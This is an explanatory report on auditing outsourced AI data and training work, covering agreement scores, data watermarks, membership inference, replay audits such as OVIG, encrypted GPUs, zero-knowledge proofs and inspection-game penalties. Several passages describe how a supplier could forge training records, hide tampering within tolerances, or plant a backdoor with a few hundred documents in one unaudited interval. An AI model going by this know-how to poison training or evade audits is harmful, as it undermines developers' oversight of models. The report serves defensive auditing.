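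These rates are a poor guide to expert suppliers. Xu and Malkin paid about $15 an hour, while Mercor pays some experts up to $200, so those experts have more to lose. But a chatbot saves an expert more time on a long report than it saves a crowd worker on a five-minute survey. The trade publication Outsource Accelerator reports that time-tracking software is meant to stop contractors from using AI to critique AI. A contractor could still consult a chatbot on a phone.

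For expensive tasks, the developer can require saved drafts, or pick some tasks at random and have the expert explain them on a video call. A worker who pasted in a chatbot's answer may struggle to say why the scoring sheet gives three points for one mistake and one for another. The call takes perhaps 20 minutes of two people's time, which is reasonable for a $2,000 task but not for a $1 summary.

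### Hidden test questions and agreement scores

When workers choose from fixed answers, a buyer can check them with hidden test questions, which look like ordinary work but have answers the buyer already knows. Suppose a worker must answer at least 16 of 20 yes-or-no test questions correctly. Someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing, so the test's power against guessing is above 99%. An honest worker who is right 90% of the time fails about 4% of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate.

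The test measures only whether the answers are right, so a worker who hands everything to a capable model will pass easily. Workers can also share the answers, as Op4G's managers did with screening questions, so the buyer has to keep replacing the test questions.

Simple questions can still catch people who use a chatbot carelessly. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a basic reading question correctly, compared with 91% of other respondents, even though the leading chatbots could answer it. The suspected users may have relied on a chatbot for the written questions and clicked through the rest.

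Some work has no known answer, such as judging whether a reply is harmful. The buyer can then give the same item to two people and see how often they agree. Two people will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers use scores that correct for chance. One of the most common is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people sort replies into harmful and harmless, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 81% of replies and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%.

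| | Half the replies are harmful | 5% of the replies are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Share each person marks as harmful | 50% | 14% |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |

In the second column, chance agreement is 0.14² + 0.86², or about 76%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.25. The two people are as accurate as before, but a buyer that required a kappa of 0.6 would reject their work because harmful replies are rare. To avoid this, the buyer can measure agreement on a batch with about as many harmful replies as harmless ones.

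Kappa can also be too high. Two workers who copy the same chatbot's answers, or two accounts that one person controls, can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Xu and Malkin found that suspected machine-written answers resembled one another more than human ones did. A sudden rise in agreement is therefore a reason to check how the workers are getting their answers.

Some disagreement is normal on subjective work. Xu and Malkin's two raters scored 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement, when they judged whether answers were machine-written, but only 0.47 when they judged how detailed the answers were. A buyer that penalises every low score could push honest workers to guess what their colleagues will say.

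### Showing that a competitor trained on the data

A developer that suspects a supplier of reselling its exclusive data can look for a copy, for example by making a test purchase. If it can't get a copy, it may have only a competitor's finished model to examine.

The oldest approach is membership inference, which means trying to work out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) did this in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* using only the model's predictions. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so the researchers trained a second model to tell those records from others by looking at the predictions. They tested the method on models that sorted records into categories, including some made with Google's and Amazon's services.

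Such tests do much worse on large language models, and many are barely better than guessing. A large model may be trained on each document only once, among billions of others, and retain very little of it.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that the tests also often flag records that closely resemble the training data but weren't in it. This is a serious problem for data purchases, because a vendor may lawfully build a very similar environment for its next customer. An accused company could use this weakness to discredit the test in court.

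*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection. To know the false-alarm rate, the accuser would have to know how the competitor's model would behave if it had never seen the data. Checking this would require training the same model again without that data, and only the competitor knows what else went into it.

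They argue that specially planted records avoid the problem. For example, a developer writes 1,000 versions of a fictional customer complaint that differ only in a random order number. It picks one at random for the dataset and keeps the rest secret. If the competitor never had the data, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the planted version is the one to which its model assigns the highest probability. The false-alarm rate is therefore 0.1%, whatever else the competitor trained on.

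A statistical watermark applies the same idea across many records, each of which gives only a faint signal. Suppose the developer has two equally good wordings for each of 1,000 tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. A model that was not trained on the data should assign the chosen wording a higher probability than the alternative in about 500 tasks. If the developer makes an accusation only when the count is 527 or more, the false-alarm rate is just under 5%. If training on the data makes the chosen wording the more probable one 55% of the time, the test will detect the training about 93% of the time. With 100 tasks and a similar false-alarm rate, it would do so only about 24% of the time.

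The 55% figure is an assumption. A developer can calculate the false-alarm rate in advance because it tossed the coin itself, but the power depends on how strongly the competitor's model has memorized the data. The developer could estimate this by training its own model on the marked tasks, though the competitor may train differently.

The poisoning experiments give some idea of how many marks might be needed, since a planted record is in effect a harmless poison. Souly and colleagues taught models a trigger with 250 documents, but Hu and colleagues found no trace of 250 shorter documents after later training, so a mark that appears only once may well disappear.

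| Method | What the developer needs | Chance of accusing an innocent company |
|---|---|---|
| Find a planted record in a copy | A copy of the suspect data | Close to zero if the record is random enough |
| Compare planted and withheld versions | The probabilities the competitor's model gives to text | Known in advance |
| Get the model to reproduce a planted record | Ordinary access to the model | Close to zero if the record is random enough |
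| Membership test on ordinary records | Usually the model's probabilities | Unknown |

The developer can download an open model's weights and calculate the probabilities the model gives to text, so it could test many of the Chinese models whose makers reportedly buy from American suppliers. Many companies that sell access to a closed model don't reveal these probabilities. The developer may then have to ask the model to complete a planted record and hope that the model has memorized the text word for word.

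These tests assume that the owner marks the data before anyone else gets it, but under a supply contract, the supplier writes the data and can keep an unmarked original. Marks that the developer adds after delivery will help trace leaks from its own systems, but not the supplier's resale of that original.

The developer therefore has to add the marks before the supplier finishes the work. It could put invented names and figures in the material it gives the supplier's experts, or have someone it trusts join the project and submit marked tasks. It should deposit the list of marks with a lawyer beforehand, so nobody can accuse it of choosing them after seeing the competitor's model. A supplier that expects marks could rewrite every task with a language model before reselling it, which would erase most differences in wording but might leave an invented company name.

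RL environments are harder to mark with text, because a model trained in one usually doesn't learn to predict the words of the task and may retain little of the wording. A developer could instead mark what the model learns to do. For example, a simulated office program might include a made-up command that saves several steps. If a competitor's model later used that command in a different program without anyone mentioning it, that would be good evidence that the model had been trained in the environment. The developer's own model would also learn the made-up command, so the developer would want to make it rare and harmless.

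## Checking outsourced computation: replay, trusted hardware and cryptographic proof

A developer that outsources a training run gets back a file of weights, which doesn't show whether the supplier ran every step it billed for, calculated at the agreed precision, or left the training data alone. Tests of the finished model may not show this either. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tampered with the training of an image classifier to make it mislabel ten chosen pictures. It mislabelled all ten, but its accuracy on an ordinary test fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

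Unlike tests from outside, checking the computation itself requires the supplier to cooperate by keeping records or using particular hardware. These checks are most useful when the supplier runs the training software, as in a fine-tuning service. A developer that rents bare machines runs its own software and can follow the training as it happens, though it still has to trust that the host hasn't tampered with the machines.

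### Early proofs of training

In each step of training, the computer uses a batch of examples to calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. It then updates the weights. An auditor who has the batch, the settings and the weights from before the step can repeat the step and compare results. Repeating part of a computation to check it is called replay.

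In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, a method for auditing training by replay. The supplier saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular points in training, and records which examples it used between them. To save work, the auditor replays only the stretches with the largest updates, on the theory that a forged record would contain sudden jumps in the weights. The auditor then measures how far the resulting weights are from the supplier's, and accepts small differences because repeating the same training rarely produces exactly the same weights.

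Researchers soon found ways around this. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forged records that took much less computation to produce than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that an auditor could defeat those forgeries by placing checkpoints closer together, but they also devised forgeries that took less computation and worked under many settings. A forger could hide false updates within the accepted gap between recorded and replayed results. It also knew that the auditor would replay the largest updates, so it could make those genuine. L-3's chip supplier had the same advantage when it chose which chips to send for testing.

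Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better theory of how training behaves. Their examples were small image classifiers, which are very different from the models that developers now pay others to train.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces proof of training data, a method for checking which data a supplier used. It relies on a model predicting examples best just after training on them. If the supplier says it used certain documents between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, the seventh should predict those documents unusually well compared with documents the model has never seen. The method also derives the order of the examples from a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one example would change the entire order, so a supplier can't easily invent a different dataset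 afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much compute as the training. In experiments on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, the test could detect when the supplier had skipped 5% of the data. Choi and colleagues also found the memory effect in models with up to 1 billion weights.

But an auditor can't test a model's memory of documents the auditor doesn't know about. Replay can reveal extra data if the auditor picks the right stretch of training to rerun, but Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect a backdoor planted with a few examples. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the training data doesn't exist until the model attempts its tasks.

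### How OVIG works

OVIG accepts the supplier's work unless a random check finds a problem. It has five steps:

1. The developer publishes the starting model, the dataset and every setting that affects training, including the order of the examples and the seeds for random numbers.
2. The supplier trains the model and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps. At the end it publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the checkpoints. If the supplier later changes a single number in one of them, the fingerprint no longer matches.
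3. Only then does a public source of randomness select the intervals to audit.
4. Each member of an audit committee loads the checkpoint from the start of a selected interval and replays the training up to the next checkpoint.
5. The committee compares the gradient at the end of its replay with the gradient at the supplier's checkpoint. The supplier gets paid only if a majority accepts the result.

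OVIG publishes the commitment on a blockchain, but a developer that does its own audit doesn't need a blockchain. The supplier could email the fingerprint to the developer, which could then choose the intervals at random.

The comparison needs a tolerance, because honest replays on different chips differ slightly. Before the job starts, the developer trains honestly for a few intervals, replays them on several kinds of GPU, and records how much the gradients differ. For each weight j, it calculates an absolute and a relative difference:

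a_j = |g_j − h_j|

r_j = a_j / max(|g_j|, |h_j|)

Here g_j is the gradient from the replay and h_j is the gradient at the original checkpoint. The developer sorts the differences for all the weights and records their size at percentiles from the 1st to the 100th. In the real audit, the difference at each of these percentiles must be no more than three times the honest value. Proof-of-Learning's single overall distance could miss a large change to a few weights when millions of others change only slightly.

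Su and colleagues tested OVIG on the language model Qwen3-4B, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. They used ten kinds of GPU, including Nvidia's A100 and AMD's MI300X but not the H100. They set the limits from the first 100 steps of honest training and checked the next 3,000 against them. At most 0.43% of the honest steps failed, even before the researchers tripled the limits.

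In each test with the tripled limits, the researchers tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals by leaving out a tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision than declared, or slightly altering the input. OVIG flagged all the tampered intervals and none of the honest ones.

They also simulated a supplier that knows the limits and makes the largest change that fits within them. This supplier could change 86 of 100 chosen answers from Qwen3-4B with no audit, but none under OVIG. When the auditor used a Proof-of-Learning distance instead, the supplier changed none if checkpoints were one step apart, but all 100 if they were 2,000 steps apart. Their version of proof of training data stopped none of the 86 changes, though Choi and colleagues had never claimed to catch tampering that small.

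An honest supplier is more likely to fail an audit when the developer reuses limits from a different job. Limits set on a dataset of maths problems rejected 1.1% of honest intervals from a general instruction dataset. If each of 25 audited intervals had an independent 1.1% chance of failing, an honest supplier would fail the audit about 24% of the time. At 0.055%, the average rate when limits were reused across datasets, it would fail about 1.4% of the time. Setting new limits for each dataset takes little effort compared with the harm of wrongly failing an honest supplier.

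Su and colleagues estimate that OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation in a million-step run when a committee of five audits 5% of the intervals. They calculated this from shorter measurements, and the run trains only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion weights. Saving checkpoints every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts storage from about 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes, but training all 4 billion weights would make each checkpoint about 160 times larger. *SciCheck* (2026) saves more space by drawing the segments to check after each pass through the data, so the supplier can delete the others straight away.

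That million-step run has 500 intervals, of which the committee checks 25. If the supplier cheats in 50, the committee has about a 93% chance of selecting at least one. If the supplier cheats in only one, the chance is 5%. These checks should expose a supplier that cheats throughout the run. But a backdoor may need only a few hundred documents, which a supplier could put in a single interval. To deter this, OVIG relies on a deposit that the supplier would forfeit if caught.

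OVIG also assumes that most of the committee is honest. A developer that trusts its own replay doesn't need a committee, but the supplier may want one, since a developer could invent a failed audit to avoid paying. OVIG isn't designed to catch cheating that doesn't noticeably change the gradients at the checkpoints. It also doesn't cover attacks on the running averages that many training methods carry from one step to the next.

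Privacy may be the biggest obstacle for a commercial developer. The committee has to see the training data and the checkpoints, so a developer worried about a supplier copying them would also have to share them with five auditors. The developer could avoid this by replaying the intervals on its own GPUs, if it has spare capacity.

### Why two honest chips disagree

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In a common 16-bit format, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 equals 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) equals 0, because the format cannot represent −65,503 and the computer rounds it to −65,504.

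A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processing units, and different chips combine the parts differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only four products to add. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.002, which is correct, while its L40S returns 0. In training, each step builds on the last, so small differences can grow.

Hawkeye avoids the problem by imitating the GPU. Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers to the chips' matrix-multiplication units to find out in what order they add, how many digits they keep along the way, when and how they round, and how they handle numbers very close to zero. They then wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPUs' bit for bit on matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096. They tested three generations of Nvidia chips, including the H100's.

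With Hawkeye, the supplier can train at full speed, and the auditor needs to know only which GPU the supplier used. But Hawkeye reproduces matrix multiplications, which are only part of a training step. An H100 takes under a millisecond to do one of the largest multiplications that Badash and colleagues tested, and an ordinary processor takes far longer. Hawkeye would therefore suit an auditor who wants to check a few multiplications, but not one who wants to replay thousands of training steps.

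The supplier can instead make its chips calculate in a way that others can repeat. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds numbers in the same order and generates the same random numbers on every device. It also treats extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's GPUs do. The team used it to train a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about 28 days. Anyone can replay a training step on a single Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and should get exactly the same numbers.

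This is the largest replayable pretraining run described in these papers, but it is tiny by commercial standards. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, it took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a fifty-thousandth of what 100,000 H100s could do in 60 days. A typical step kept all 48 GPUs busy for 28 seconds. At the same efficiency, one H100 would take about 22 minutes to replay that step and more than three and a half years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps, but that wouldn't work for a developer with secret data.

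Exact replay is easier if the auditor has the same kind of GPU as the supplier. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, training only small add-ons and leaving the original weights unchanged. They used settings that always add numbers in the same order, and all 2,100 steps they replayed matched exactly. When replay is exact, the auditor doesn't need to allow a margin of error, where a supplier could hide small changes. But these settings slow every training step, whether or not anyone audits it. For the 7-billion-weight model, the settings and record-keeping added 13% to 50% to training time, depending on the length of the text.

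In one trial, Xia and colleagues falsified two records and skipped one update in a 100-step run. The auditor drew ten steps at random, passed the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the supplier had reported no change in the weights. By then it had replayed 34 steps, because each check had to start from an earlier checkpoint. The audit took about 145 seconds, or 40% of the 363 seconds that the training had taken, and would have taken longer if it had continued to the last two steps.

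Another test concentrated the checks on steps where the supplier's reported figures looked odd. This cut the audit time by 49% to 67% when the supplier had used the wrong learning rate, which controls the size of each update. When the supplier had skipped updates, the odd-looking steps were the wrong ones to check, and the audit took 38% longer. A supplier that writes its own reports can also make a bad step look normal, so the auditor still has to check some steps at random.

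If a developer has already trained the same model independently and got a different result, it can find where the two runs diverged without replaying everything. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the two sides compare fingerprints from halfway through the run to learn which half contains the first disagreement, then repeat the comparison within that half. About 20 comparisons narrow a million steps down to one. The largest model tested was GPT-2, with 117 million weights. The supplier also records how its GPU rounded numbers so that different chips can get the same result. Su and colleagues calculated that these records would take more than 1,000 times as much space as OVIG's checkpoints.

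### Attestation and encrypted GPUs

Replay can't stop a supplier from copying a model, because the supplier has access to the weights and data during training. Encrypted computing can make copying much harder. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a machine whose memory the hardware encrypts with keys that the host's software never has.

Nvidia has extended this protection to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the company's recent Blackwell chips also encrypt data moving between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same system. The host's administrators can't read the model weights, the users' prompts or the model's answers, even while the GPU is working on them.

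To confirm that the machine is in this mode, the developer asks for an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware is present and which software the machine loaded at start-up. The signature traces back to a key from the chip's manufacturer, so a supplier can't pass off a cheaper card by changing the name the card reports. The developer sends its secrets only after checking the statement. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so the developer still has to make sure its own program doesn't leak the weights.

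Encrypted mode protects less on older chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), an H100 in this mode protects its traffic with the processor, but not its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. On the newer B300, a developer can confirm that the GPUs are in encrypted mode. But the host manages the switch that connects them, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) points out that the developer can't yet verify the software and routing tables that control it.

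That paper covers groups of up to eight GPUs, while a large training run uses thousands. Encryption also reduces speed. Chips of the H100's generation answered requests at close to normal speed when most of the work was calculation, but slowed down on jobs that moved a lot of data.

Researchers with physical access to servers have also defeated some of these protections, so encrypted mode protects better against a curious administrator than against a host willing to open the machine. Even without opening it, the host can measure electricity use, see how much data moves, and switch the machine off.

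### Spot checks from trusted hardware

Many GPUs in use have no encrypted mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a protected CPU to check an unprotected GPU. The CPU keeps the official copy of the weights, and the GPU calculates the gradients. At random steps that the supplier can't predict, the CPU recalculates the gradient and compares the two results.

This method is designed for differentially private training, which adds noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. The noise makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim it was added. Training entirely on the protected processor took 8 to 9 times as long as ordinary private training on a GPU, whereas spot checks added only 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time. The language models in these tests had about 355 million weights.

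If the processor checks each step with probability p, and the GPU cheats in M steps, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^M

Checking 6% of steps would catch a GPU that cheated in 50 steps about 95% of the time. Ge and colleagues chose to tolerate fewer than 50 bad steps, or under 1% of a run. In their experiments, cheating in 50 steps improved the model by less than one point on five of the six tasks and by 2.3 points on the other. But they assumed the cheater was a company that wanted a better model, and a supplier planting a backdoor might need fewer steps.

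Their way of handling rounding could be useful in other replay audits. The processor adds up even small differences and stops the run when the total gets too large, so a supplier that stays just under the limit at every step would soon exceed the total allowed. When a single difference is unusually large, the processor recalculates the step with more digits to see whether rounding could explain it.

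A similar method helps when a developer fine-tunes another company's closed model and isn't allowed to see the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the company running the model saves intermediate results during training and sends the developer fingerprints of them. The developer later picks some training steps and layers, and protected hardware repeats that part of the training and compares the results.

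None of these checks records how much work a chip did or for whom, but compute receipts would. They are one possible use of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposal to put a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case with each AI chip. That processor could sign a record of the chip's work, and a developer could compare the total with its bill. If the receipts cover every hour, they should also show whether another customer's job ran on a reserved chip. But this would require new hardware, and it has not been demonstrated on a training run comparable to OVIG's.

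### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a supplier can prove mathematically that it carried out a specified computation, without revealing the secret inputs. The person checking the proof doesn't have to repeat the work or trust a chip manufacturer. Checking usually takes seconds or less, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), but producing the proof is slow.

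The supplier first publishes commitments to the weights and data. It then rewrites the training step as a huge set of equations in whole numbers. To prove that the equations hold, it answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if it had cheated. Much of the work in training consists of very long sums, and a technique called sumcheck halves the number of terms to be checked with each challenge. A sum of a billion terms therefore takes about 30 challenges. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the supplier proves that each result appears in a table of correct answers.

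Producing the proof takes a lot of computation and memory because it has to cover every intermediate result as well as the final weights. Proving a single fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the software has to handle one layer at a time to fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU. The equations also use much longer numbers than AI chips are built for.

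For models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights, proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes on a GPU, about 1,000 times as long as running the step. At four minutes each, 10,000 steps would take about four weeks to prove, compared with about 40 minutes to run. The supplier could prove only a random selection of steps, which would bring back the risk of missing a few bad ones.

Proofs that a hosted model produced a given answer are getting faster. One system took just under 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed a 2,048-token text. The company Attestable has since reported a speed of 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, a model more than twice as large. Xia and colleagues caution that the speeds are not directly comparable because the systems differ in security and precision, but even a rough comparison suggests a large improvement. Buyers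 worried that a host has substituted a different model may therefore be able to use such proofs sooner than buyers of training can.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well the finished model scores on text chosen by the auditor, rather than proving the training steps, so the computation needed for the proof doesn't grow with the length of the training. For a 13-billion-weight model, the proof took about two minutes. This helps an outside auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights, but a developer that has received them can run the test itself. A good score also wouldn't show that the supplier had followed the agreed procedure.

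Many developers also wouldn't get the secrecy they need from these proofs. The proofs hide the weights and data from the auditor, which would solve OVIG's privacy problem, but not from the supplier, which needs to see everything to produce the proof.

### What each method can detect

A supplier can pass a replay audit and still keep copies of the dataset and the model weights. Replay shows that the supplier did the declared job in the parts the auditor checked. The result would be the same if the supplier had sold the dataset to a competitor or a technician had copied the weights.

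Replay also does little to detect overbilling. If a supplier finishes a job in 800 GPU-hours and charges for 1,000, every step will still match. To catch the overcharge, the developer needs records of when each chip was working, for example from its own monitoring or from compute receipts, if those ever become available.

| Method | Diverted or withheld GPU time | Skipped or substituted work | Copied weights or data | Largest scale tested |
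|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | No | Weak against a skilled forger | No | Small image classifiers in the early attacks; Qwen3-4B in Su and colleagues' comparison |
| Proof of training data | No | Finds skipped data, but can miss small additions | No | 1 billion weights |
| OVIG | No | Yes, if it changes the gradients in an audited interval | No | 4-billion-weight model, with about 1 billion weights trained in a test of honest replay |
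| Exact replay | No | Yes, in the steps replayed | No | Pretraining: 1.61 billion weights on 48 GPUs; fine-tuning: 14 billion weights |
| Hawkeye | No | Yes, in the multiplications checked | No | Matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 |
| Attestation with encrypted GPUs | Shows which chips are present when asked | Shows which software the machine loaded | Prevents copying by the host's software, but is weaker against physical attacks | Groups of up to eight GPUs |
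| Spot checks from a protected processor | No | Yes, if the cheating is frequent | No | About 355 million weights |
| Compute receipts | Yes, if they cover every chip and hour | Only if they also identify the job | No | Proposal |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No | Yes, in everything proved | No, the supplier still sees both | Fine-tuning steps: 13 billion weights; answers: 31 billion |

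## How often to audit, and how large the penalty must be

To turn a detection method into an audit policy, a developer has to decide how much to check and how heavily to penalize a supplier that fails. Both decisions depend on how likely the audit is to catch a cheating supplier.

### How many items to inspect

Suppose a supplier delivers K items, such as training tasks or stretches of a training run, and m of them are bad. The developer inspects n items at random, and each inspection reliably recognises a bad one. The first item is good with probability (K − m)/K. If it is, K − m − 1 of the remaining K − 1 items are good, so the next is good with probability (K − m − 1)/(K − 1), and so on. Multiplying these n fractions gives the chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance q of catching at least one bad item is therefore

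q = 1 − [(K − m)/K] × [(K − m − 1)/(K − 1)] × … × [(K − m − n + 1)/(K − n + 1)]

When m is small compared with K, this is close to 1 − (1 − n/K)^m.

If 10 of the 1,000 items in a delivery are bad, inspecting 100 gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Reaching 95% takes 258 inspections, roughly a quarter of the delivery. The same 95% chance takes 950 inspections if only one item is bad and 29 if 100 are.

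In a very large delivery, the sample size an auditor needs depends much more on the share of bad items than on the total number of items. If 1% are bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the supplier delivered 100,000 items or 10 million. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) uses random sampling to check that a storage company still has a customer's file. The customer asks for proof that the company holds a few randomly chosen blocks, without downloading the whole file. A developer could check stored datasets this way, though the test can't show whether the company has made another copy.

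Inspections also miss some bad items. If inspecting a bad item detects the problem only 80% of the time, the chance of catching the supplier in the first example falls from 65% to about 57%.

### How large the penalty must be

Let g be what the supplier gains by cheating and L what it loses if the developer catches it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. A supplier that reasons this way, and cares only about its average profit, will stay honest if

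q × L > g

Suppose the 10 bad items save the supplier $1 million.

| Items inspected out of 1,000 | Chance of catching the supplier | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | $10.4 million |
| 67 | 50% | $2.0 million |
| 100 | 65% | $1.53 million |
| 258 | 95% | $1.05 million |

The supplier can also choose how much to cheat. If each bad item saves $100,000 and the penalty is a flat $1.6 million, cheating on 10 items doesn't pay when the developer inspects 100. But cheating on 20 saves $2 million. The developer would catch this about 88% of the time, for an average penalty of $1.4 million, so the supplier would still profit on average.

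A better contract makes the supplier repay everything it saved by cheating and also pay a fine. With 100 inspections, a fine of just over $900,000 would then deter cheating on any number of items. A single bad item is the hardest case to deter because the developer has only a 10% chance of finding it. After finding one bad item, the developer would have to inspect the whole delivery to work out the repayment.

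The settlement rule in OVIG, the replay audit for outsourced training, adds three things to the simple condition. An honest supplier may fail the audit by mistake, with probability a. A supplier that fails also loses its payment R, as well as its deposit L. And cheating may bring a private benefit V, such as a bribe for planting a backdoor, if the audit misses it. Su and colleagues compare the average profit from honest work with the average profit from cheating, and find that honesty pays better when

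(q − a) × (R + L) > g + (1 − q) × V

The calculated deposit for a small fine-tuning job with a million steps and a checkpoint every 2,000 falls from about $2,436 when the committee audits 1% of the run to $493 at 5% and $181 at 15%. These figures are almost exactly $24.34 divided by the audited share, plus the committee's fee. This is the rule for a supplier that cheats in one interval, where the chance of detection equals the audited share.

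More auditing doesn't always reduce the deposit, because the deposit also has to cover the committee's fee. With a checkpoint at every step, checking is so expensive that raising the audited share from 10% to 15% increases the deposit from $714 to $868.

These deposits are small because they only have to outweigh savings on computing. Suppose a competitor offered the supplier $1 million to plant a backdoor in one interval. With 5% of intervals audited and Su and colleagues' allowance of 0.5% for false rejections, the payment and deposit together would have to exceed about $21 million to deter the supplier.

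*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) defines a "deterrence ratio", g/(q − a), where g is the gain from cheating, q is the chance of detecting it, and a is the chance of accusing an honest supplier. The penalty has to cover the highest ratio across all the ways of cheating and all the conditions the supplier might face, including the rental price in the case of compute. At Nebius's October price, secretly reselling 1,000 H100s would bring in about $3.2 million a month. If a monthly audit had a 50% chance of catching this and never accused an honest supplier, the penalty would have to exceed $6.4 million, and twice that if rents doubled.

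### Why audits must be unpredictable

So far we have assumed a fixed audit rate, but a developer that never finds cheating will be tempted to stop paying for audits. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1960s, when it came up in arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. He warned that the other side might tamper with the items to make a violation harder to find, a problem that ordinary quality control doesn't have because machine faults aren't deliberate.

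*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the simplest version of the game. Applied to a supplier, it has the payoffs below, where k is the cost of an audit and r is the developer's gain from catching a cheat. In this version, an audit always detects cheating, L > g, and r > k.

| | Supplier is honest | Supplier cheats |
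|---|---|---|
| Developer audits | Developer: −k; supplier: 0 | Developer: r − k; supplier: g − L |
| Developer doesn't audit | Developer: 0; supplier: 0 | Developer: 0; supplier: g |

The only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, is for both to choose at random, the developer whether to audit and the supplier whether to cheat. If the developer always audits, the supplier stays honest and the audits waste money. If the developer then stops auditing, the supplier cheats, which makes auditing worthwhile again.

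Suppose a supplier gains g by cheating and pays a penalty L if an audit catches it. An audit costs the developer k, and catching a cheat is worth r. Let y be the probability of an audit and x the probability of cheating. The supplier is indifferent between cheating and honesty when g − yL = 0, so y = g/L. The developer is indifferent about auditing when xr − k = 0, so x = k/r. If cheating gains $1 million and the penalty is $4 million, the developer audits 25% of the time. If an audit costs $50,000 and catching a cheat is worth $1 million, the supplier cheats 5% of the time.

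Doubling the penalty to $8 million leaves cheating at 5%, because the developer responds by halving its audit rate. Tsebelis (1990) drew the same conclusion in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) also draws it, for a setting where one AI model does a task and another audits it.

Ishikawa and Fontanari got a different result by simulating limited numbers of offenders and inspectors who copy more successful peers. High penalties and penalties barely above the gain from offending both suppressed crime, while medium ones worked worst. When inspectors were very rare, the size of the penalty made no difference. These results depend on people learning by imitation, so they are a weak guide to how a few large companies with lawyers would behave.

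A more practical solution is for the developer to commit to an audit rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends an idea of the mathematician Michael Maschler, in which the inspector announces a random schedule and sticks to it. In the example above, a supplier that knows the developer will audit 26% of the time, whatever happens, does best by never cheating. The developer audits about as often as before, but cheating falls from 5% to zero. A higher penalty now helps too, because the developer can commit to fewer audits.

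The supplier has to believe the developer's promise to audit, but once the supplier is honest, each audit costs $50,000 and finds nothing, so the developer has a reason to skip it. The developer could pay an outside auditor in advance and use a public random number to set the dates, so that it can't quietly skip any.

The supplier also mustn't be able to tell when the audits have run out. In von Stengel's game, the inspected party can count visits and stays honest only while some remain. A developer that promises exactly four audits a year and finishes them by August leaves the supplier free to cheat for the rest of the year. It would be safer to decide at random each month whether to audit, with the same probability every time.

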